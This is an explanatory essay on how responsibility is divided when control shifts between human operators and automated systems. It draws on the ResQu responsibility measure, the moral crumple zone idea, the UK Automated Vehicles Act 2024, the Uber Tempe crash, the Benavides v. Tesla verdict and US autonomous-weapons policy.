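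Both the users and the developers of an AI agent can be at fault. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Benjamin Lange and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent's cooperation should depend on its user behaving appropriately, and that the agent might disengage from a user who doesn't. Developers who built such an agent would gain some control over what users do with it. On McFarland's reasoning, they would also take on more responsibility for what the agent agreed to and what it refused.

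### Putting a number on the operator's share

Douer and Meyer built their ResQu model to measure how much an operator contributes to what she and a machine do together. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a choice between two options, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 when both options are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The operator's responsibility score is

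Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action. Y is everything on the automation's side, including its measurements, its analysis of them and the action it selected. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The model has no sources of variation besides the automation and the operator, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the operator. A score of 0 means that the automation fully determines the final action, and a score of 1 means that the action is independent of the automation.

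For example, suppose the rescue drone classifies each warm shape as a person or an animal, giving each answer half the time, and the operator makes the final decision. If she follows the drone 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer it gives, her final decisions are also evenly split, so H(Z) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

which is also her score.

| How often she follows the drone | Score |
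|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 0.47 |
| 99 per cent | 0.08 |
| 100 per cent | 0 |
| Never (she always decides the opposite) | 0 |

The last row shows a limit of the measure. An operator who reverses all of the drone's answers changes every result but scores 0, because anyone who knows the drone's answer can predict hers. An operator who ignores the drone and tosses a coin scores 1. The score measures how far the final decisions vary independently of the machine, regardless of whether the operator's judgement is good or bad.

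Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, with an operator who always makes the final decision. They assumed that she is perfectly rational and knows how good the weapon is. In their numerical example, her responsibility score fell below 20 per cent once the weapon was more than twice as good as she was at distinguishing targets from non-targets. When their abilities were equal, her score was 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor at the task and 40 to 60 per cent if both were good.

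Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because an operator may have the final word and still contribute very little. Their calculations support this. They also find that being in the loop or on the loop can give the same score, but that result depends on ignoring time, and therefore ignoring cases where the operator fails to respond.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

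*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments with students in Tel Aviv that tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

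The experimenters varied how much the lengths overlapped, so some students could judge more accurately than others. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and another that classified 87 per cent correctly. The calculated score in the table is the model's prediction for a perfectly rational inspector, and the measured score comes from what the students did. "Felt" responsibility comes from a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7.

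| Student | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted the order well but was far off in the second row. These students should almost always have followed the light, but they overestimated themselves and overruled it too often. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles. Their extra causal responsibility came largely from extra mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat a high responsibility score as a goal.

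In the second experiment, 30 less accurate students again used the accurate system, once with its original setting and once with a more cautious one that caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. As the model predicted, they relied much less on the system with the cautious setting. Their measured responsibility rose from 43 per cent with the original setting to 85 per cent with the cautious one, and their felt responsibility rose from 2.3 to 4.2.

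Across the six conditions in both experiments, average measured responsibility correlated at 0.98 with the calculated values and at 0.94 with how responsible students felt. These correlations rest on only six averages, and a high correlation can coexist with a large error, as the second row of the table shows. How responsible students felt depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed. An operator who wrongly believes her drone is excellent may therefore feel less responsible than she is.

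*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor there alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors develops a fault and signals that a full container is empty. Each container empties nearly five times a day, so 99.975 per cent of the alerts are correct.

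The operator can climb up and look inside, but the delay costs about 750 shekels, while flushing a full container costs 5,040 on average. Operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Even when an operator suspects that an alert is false, there is only about a 0.2 per cent chance that he is right. Flushing at once therefore loses about 11 shekels on average, compared with nearly 750 for going to look. The rational policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a score of zero.

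The researchers then described a false alert to five employees in different jobs. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The operator obeyed the alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five employees thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held him highly or fully responsible.

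Five people are too few to show how common this reaction is, and all of them knew that the decision had turned out badly. In the laboratory, where nobody asked about a particular disaster, students also rated another person as more responsible than themselves. But the two sets of ratings came from different questions, and they followed the same pattern once the researchers put them on a common scale.

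The supervisor's reason was that the operator could have called him before flushing. The calculation compares only flushing with climbing up to look, and a phone call would have taken much less effort than the climb. The supervisor has a point if the operator had some reason to doubt the alert. Without such a reason, operators would have had to call about every alert, making more than 140 calls a day across the factory to prevent one mistake a month.

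### Why a low score is not an excuse

A ResQu score is an average over many decisions, so it can't settle who is responsible for one of them. The drone operator who follows the machine 99 per cent of the time scores 0.08, but if she overrules a correct sighting and leaves a walker behind, she is responsible for that decision, however often she has agreed with the drone. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their scores don't assess past events. To fill this gap, their *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) introduces three further measures, two of which apply to a single past interaction.

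A low score also doesn't explain the operator's behaviour. She may follow the drone every time because she has checked its record and knows she can't improve on it, or because she approves everything without looking. Her score is 0 in both cases, but in the second she has neglected her duty as operator, and a score that reflects this neglect can't excuse it.

A score of 0 for the operator doesn't mean that no human contributed. Y includes everything the developers decided, as well as the machine's own measurements. The formula divides the outcome between the operator and the automation, but it doesn't divide the automation's share among the people who built, bought and deployed it. An investigator following McFarland's argument would examine those people's roles next.

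### Blame that stays with the operator

Control of a machine may move to developers and commanders while its operator still takes the blame for failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, despite having had only limited control over it.

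One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. They made serious errors and stalled the aircraft. But the aircraft's designers and the airline had arranged for pilots to spend most of a flight monitoring the automation, and to take over when the instruments were least reliable. Anyone who begins the account when the autopilot disconnected will see only the pilots' errors and miss these earlier decisions.

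The dairy operator fits the description as well. Four colleagues blamed him for obeying an alert that he had every statistical reason to obey, and none of them mentioned the people who had chosen a sensor with this fault. A control system that recorded when each container was last filled might have flagged the alert as doubtful.

The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. An operator may have no control at the moment of an accident because she gave it up earlier, for example by watching a film when she had agreed to watch the road. In that case she is not a crumple zone, just as a drunk driver who can no longer steer straight is not one. To tell whether an operator is a crumple zone, an investigator has to find out what she knew, and what her employer had told her to do, when she could still have chosen differently.

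A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can look alike, because the operator had little control in both. But nobody deserves the blame in a responsibility gap, so the remedy might be to avoid using machines that create one. If the operator is a moral crumple zone, others may well deserve the blame, and the remedy is to investigate them.

### Tracking and tracing

Much of the debate about responsibility for machines now concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate that came into use before anyone had settled what it required. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

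- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A drone that flies alone could meet both if it reliably avoids what its team wants it to avoid and someone who understands its weaknesses has accepted responsibility for sending it out. An operator in the loop, however, may provide no meaningful control. Douer and Meyer take an example from Horowitz and Scharre, in which someone in an isolated room authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button every time a light comes on. She takes an active part in each attack but has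 no information of her own, so the weapon doesn't respond to any reasons of hers.

In ResQu, Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires the human in the system to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical account, however, the developers and the commander could keep meaningful control between them even if the operator's ResQu score were zero. The philosophical account seems to describe a machine whose rules people have settled in advance better, while ResQu is more useful for finding out whether the operator's role is only nominal.

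The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. The manager wanted the payment page quickly and the programmer wanted it tested, so the agent could not have tracked both. The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person but gives no way to compare several. A company can also easily fake compliance by naming a "responsible person" in every file, but the condition is met only if she understands the machine and can influence its use.

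### One drone fault in two phases

Suppose the rescue drone's collision detector misses thin, leafless branches because the developers trained and tested it only in summer. The team leader, acting as commander, sends the drone out in January. It clips a branch, falls and breaks a ground team member's arm. The accident could happen in either of two phases of the mission.

| | Open ground | Forest edge |
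|---|---|---|
| Who steers | The drone, which flies into a lone dead tree | The operator, who flies into a branch |
| What the detector should have done | Steered the drone around the tree | Sounded an alarm |
| The operator's duty at that moment | To search the camera image for people | To steer safely |
| Her ResQu score for steering | 0 | Close to 1 |

Over open ground, the operator could have pressed the stop button, but only if she had been looking for branches when the team had told her to look for people. Blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. The developers are responsible for releasing a detector they had never tested in winter, unless they warned the team. If they did, much of the responsibility passes to the team leader, who launched the drone anyway. The drone failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to a fact that mattered to everyone involved. It met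 the tracing condition only if someone understood what the detector could miss.

At the forest edge, the operator chose the path that led into the branch, and watching for branches was part of her job. How much blame she deserves depends on what the team had told her about the alarm. If they had told her it was only a backup, she should have kept looking. If the camera can't show thin branches and the procedure was to rely on the alarm, she did what the team asked. The developers made the same mistake as before, and it contributed to the accident just as it would have over open ground. The operator's responsibility is in addition to theirs.

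The accident could also happen during the handover between the two phases. Suppose the drone flies at 5 metres a second and gives the operator the steering 10 metres before the branch. The log will record that a human was steering when the drone crashed, but she had only two seconds to look up from the camera image, understand the situation and turn. Drivers in take-over studies needed longer than that on average just to begin to respond. If the handover had come 50 metres before the branch, she would have had ten seconds. The developers who set that distance in the software, or the team leader who set it in the flight plan, decided how much control she would actually have.

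## How laws and courts follow changes of control

The drone's log shows who was steering when it crashed, but a court needs a legal rule to decide who is responsible for the crash. Some rules assign responsibility to whoever had control when something went wrong. Others assign it to whoever holds a certain role, such as driver or commander, regardless of what the machine is doing. For most of the history of the car, the two kinds of rule gave the same result, because the person in the driver's seat was also driving. They can give different results when a car drives itself for part of a trip.

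### The user-in-charge

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a driver's criminal liability follow control from moment to moment. It applies to cars that pass a "self-driving test", which requires a feature designed to let the car travel autonomously, safely and legally, and capable of doing so. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The definition depends partly on what people are doing, as the relational view of autonomy would suggest. A car that steers itself while its driver has to watch the road does not travel autonomously under the Act, however good its software is. A car might also pass the test for motorways but fail it for town centres.

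Suppose a driver in a motorway queue switches on an authorised traffic-jam feature. She becomes the *user-in-charge*, a person who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives her immunity from any offence that arises from the way the car is driven, so she commits no offence if the feature runs a red light.

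The immunity covers only some of what a driver can do wrong. The law still treats her as the driver for other purposes, and it excludes her condition and qualifications from "the way in which a vehicle is driven", so she must be sober and licensed. She also commits an offence if she uses the car while it is in a dangerous state that would have been obvious to a careful user when she engaged the feature. Tampering with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised area removes the immunity. Moving to the back seat doesn't end her role, because the law treats her as the driver until someone else takes over or the feature is disengaged.

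The company's position, by contrast, does not change during the trip. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act therefore uses both kinds of rule: the driver's liability changes from moment to moment, while the company's role is fixed. The company does not take over the driver's criminal liability, so it does not stand trial in the driver's place when the feature runs the red light.

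The Act provides for licensed operators, who are responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody in charge inside the car.

### When the car asks the driver to take over

A *transition demand* is a request from the car that the user-in-charge take control by the end of a set period. The Act does not specify the period in seconds, but it requires the government to make rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the period is long enough for her to prepare and take control, and that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. The car must also alert her again when the period ends, and deal safely with the situation if she has not responded.

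The table assumes a period of ten seconds.

| Time after the demand | What happens | The driver's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 seconds | The car keeps driving and waits for her | She keeps her immunity until she takes control |
| 6 seconds | She takes the wheel | She answers for her own driving from now on |
| After 10 seconds | She has not responded, and the car has to deal with this safely, perhaps by stopping | She loses her immunity for what happens from now on, unless the car fails to deal safely with her silence and this causes the offence |

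The Act also covers harm that begins before the handover and ends after it. Suppose the feature steers towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. She keeps her immunity for the results of what the car did before she took over, unless her own conduct afterwards also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. A rule based only on who was steering at impact would blame her. The Act's rule is sensible, since drivers in take-over studies needed much longer than half a second on average just to begin responding.

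The rule for ignored demands is stricter, but a driver who loses her immunity is not automatically guilty. The law then applies to her own behaviour, and does not attribute to her any movements of the car that she didn't cause. A driver who ignored the demand because she wanted to finish a film would be in serious legal trouble. One who had a stroke would have a good defence under ordinary criminal law, though the immunity provisions contain no exception for illness.

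British drivers cannot rely on any of this yet. The government cannot authorise a car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first one. Lightwood (2026) announced a draft on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. According to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contained ten principles, the consultation was to close on 9 September, and full implementation was expected in the second half of 2027. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* also gives 2027 as its target. A 2018 law let ministers list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that ministers had not listed any. Under the new scheme, restrictions on how companies market automated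 vehicles will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which was in control at the time. The job of the operator in the driver's seat was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

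The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. The table is based on the board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
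| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in its path, can no longer steer around it, and begins a one-second pause in braking | Looking down |
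| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The system had no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator. After the pause, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

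A short calculation shows how the operator's options changed. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 times gravity on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second, so it needed about 22 metres to stop. An operator who braked hard within about two and a half seconds could have stopped in time. When she looked up, about a second before impact, the car had roughly 18 metres left and needed about 20, even with no reaction time at all. She was formally in control throughout, but by then she could no longer stop the car.

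The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The investigators found that she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and had looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. They thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

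The NTSB also listed contributing causes, most of them from long before the trip. Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little about operators who became complacent. It had replaced two-person teams with single operators and rarely checked the recordings of them at work. Arizona's transport department had supervised the testing inadequately. Drugs may have impaired the judgement of the pedestrian, who crossed where there was no crosswalk.

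The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Volvo let Uber design the test car so that this system switched off whenever Uber's was in control. They did this because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

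In March 2019 the Yavapai County prosecutor, who had taken over the question of Uber's criminal liability, found no basis for charging the company. Maricopa County prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Convicting the operator was defensible because watching the road was almost her whole job, and she lost the ability to act by looking away. But the case shows that criminal law is much easier to apply to a person in the driver's role than to the work of a company. The operator's failure lasted a few minutes, while Uber's was spread over months of decisions about software, staffing and supervision. Perhaps no one who made those decisions was careless enough to commit a crime. The NTSB's findings do not show that anyone was, since its investigations do not assign fault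 or liability.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, something prosecutors in Arizona did not do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone, bent down for it, went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

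Autopilot was a Level 2 system that combined adaptive cruise control with automatic lane-keeping, so McGee had to watch the road at all times. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, gives the facts as they stood before the trial.

| Function | Before McGee pressed the accelerator | After he pressed it |
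|---|---|---|
| Keeping the car in its lane | Autopilot | Autopilot |
| Speed | Autopilot, up to 45 miles an hour on that road | McGee, at up to 62 |
| Emergency braking | Available | Disputed |
| Watching for stop signs and obstacles | McGee | McGee |

Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control's speed limit but left Autopilot on, and the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned McGee that cruise control would not brake. He received no other alert until about 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot displayed a visual warning and shut itself down without stating a cause. At 62 miles an hour, the car covered about 46 metres in that time. It had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn him about them or brake.

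The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and he accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at his speed. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", or lockouts from Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. The case against Tesla rested partly on the same history, because the company had recorded his misuse without significantly restricting his use of the feature. Tesla also let drivers engage Autopilot on country roads like this one, although according to its manual the steering feature was meant only for highways and limited-access roads.

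In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the victims' experts had only speculated that different warnings or restrictions would have changed his behaviour. Tesla has a point about causation. One of those experts had conceded before the trial that McGee might have been using his phone even without Autopilot, and disabling the system would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. But he might have looked down for a shorter time if he had been steering himself.

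In August 2025 the jury attributed 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the remaining 67 per cent to McGee, who was not a defendant at the trial. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) puts the award against Tesla at $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The compensation is Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million:

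0.33 × 129 ≈ 43

The jury's percentages divide only the compensation, and Tesla has to pay the punitive damages on top of its share. Tesla argued that Florida law capped the punitive damages at three times that share, or about $127 million, and that the US Constitution required a still lower figure.

Judge Beth Bloom ruled in February 2026 that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in July supporting reversal. In September, the victims argued in reply that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla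 Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The jury could weigh what McGee did over the last minute against design choices Tesla had made years earlier, without having to decide who was driving at the moment of impact. A rule based only on who was in control at that moment might have left out Tesla's choices, because Autopilot had shut down before the collision and only McGee was in control. For this reason, the US road-safety agency's crash-reporting rules count driver assistance as involved if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

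### Duties of commanders and operators

With some weapons, nobody is in control when the harm occurs, so the law needs to impose duties that people can carry out beforehand. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Unlike the EU's definition of an autonomous drone, this definition includes machines that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

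The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require someone to approve each attack, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It assigns duties to several roles:

- Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions and give trained operators an interface they can readily understand.
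- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them.
- Commanders and operators must use the weapon with appropriate care, within the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive also covers some changes of control. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link may not start choosing new targets by itself. The drone team needed the same kind of allocation rule for a lost link, but this one bars the machine from taking over the missing person's function.

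Fixed duties suit weapons better than a rule that assigns responsibility to whoever is in control at each moment. A commander who sends out a weapon that searches for targets for hours should not escape responsibility because she was asleep when it fired. But the directive is an internal policy and creates no offences. It sets out each person's duties, but not who is responsible for a death if everyone fulfilled them. That has to be settled under military law and the law of war, and war crimes generally require intent or something close to it.

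States have tried since 2014 to agree on rules for autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its draft covered weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. The group discussed measures including limits on targets, duration and area, and a responsible chain of human command. States had adopted no agreement by the end of 2025. Many of them had also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted in December 2024 for further consultations. Assembly resolutions can pass by majority vote, but they do not bind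 states as a treaty would.

### What the records can prove

A rule that changes with who is in control depends on knowing who had control at each moment. When an authorisation covers several features, the British Act requires that it be possible to tell which one, if any, is engaged. The government can demand information and interviews from the company. A company that withholds required safety information, or gives false information relevant to safety, commits an offence unless it can prove that it took all reasonable care.

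These powers help regulators more than they help the driver. To use her immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that she had not let a transition demand run out. The best evidence will usually be in the car or on a company's servers. If a company loses the log, the driver could end up worse off than the company, even though the immunity is meant to protect her. A fairer rule would presume that the feature was engaged whenever a company cannot produce a record it had a duty to keep. The Act allows rules on collecting and sharing data, but leaves their content to later regulations.

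Her burden is lighter if she says the car failed to deal safely with her silence. She then needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The Tempe investigation shows how useful independent records can be. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet for communicating with the driving system, which would have been part of her job. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes of the trip. Without those records and the camera facing her, it might have looked as if her work equipment had distracted her. But US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil claims for damages, so a victim's family has to establish the same facts with other evidence.

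In the Benavides case, the handling of the crash records became an issue in itself. Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up* (2026) reports that the victims' lawyers introduced recovered crash data and that Tesla challenged its extraction. Tesla wants a new trial partly because, it says, the jury heard about its handling of the data even though the judge had rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. The records timed the dashboard warning to a thousandth of a second, but they did not settle whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking, which the two sides still disputed before trial.

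### Shared control and the person who cannot act

The British Act works well for complete handovers of control but barely addresses partial ones. It gives drivers immunity only when the car is driving and they don't have to monitor it. McGee would not have qualified, because Autopilot required him to watch the road, and neither would the operator in Tempe. This keeps the rule clear but leaves out the cars in which shared control confuses drivers most. A jury can handle these cases by assigning percentages of fault. However, nobody can predict those percentages, and the victims in Florida waited more than six years for a verdict that is still under appeal.

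When several companies build one machine, naming a single responsible company makes a regulator's work easier. The British register of authorisations must identify the authorised entity, so a regulator doesn't first have to find out whether the fault lay in a sensor, a map or the brakes. In a case like Tempe, one company would have had to answer for the whole car, including the decision to switch off the Volvo's braking. But a supplier with a large share of the fault may attract less scrutiny because the company on the register is easier to reach. Dividing fault among the companies can reflect the supplier's part more accurately, but only if someone brings the supplier into the case and can prove what it did.

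All these approaches are hard to apply when a person is formally in control but unable to act. Suppose the rescue drone hands over the steering two seconds before it reaches a branch. Under a rule like the British one, the operator would keep her immunity for the drone's earlier course, and the team would have to explain why it gave her so little time. A directive that required only appropriate care would leave a court to decide what care was possible in two seconds. A jury could blame the developers for the late handover and still assign her part of the blame for not watching.

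The legal outcome should also depend on why the operator could not act. The operator in Tempe neglected her job by looking away, while the drone operator was doing hers. A log of who had the controls would not show this difference, so a court would also need each operator's instructions and a record of what she was doing before the handover.
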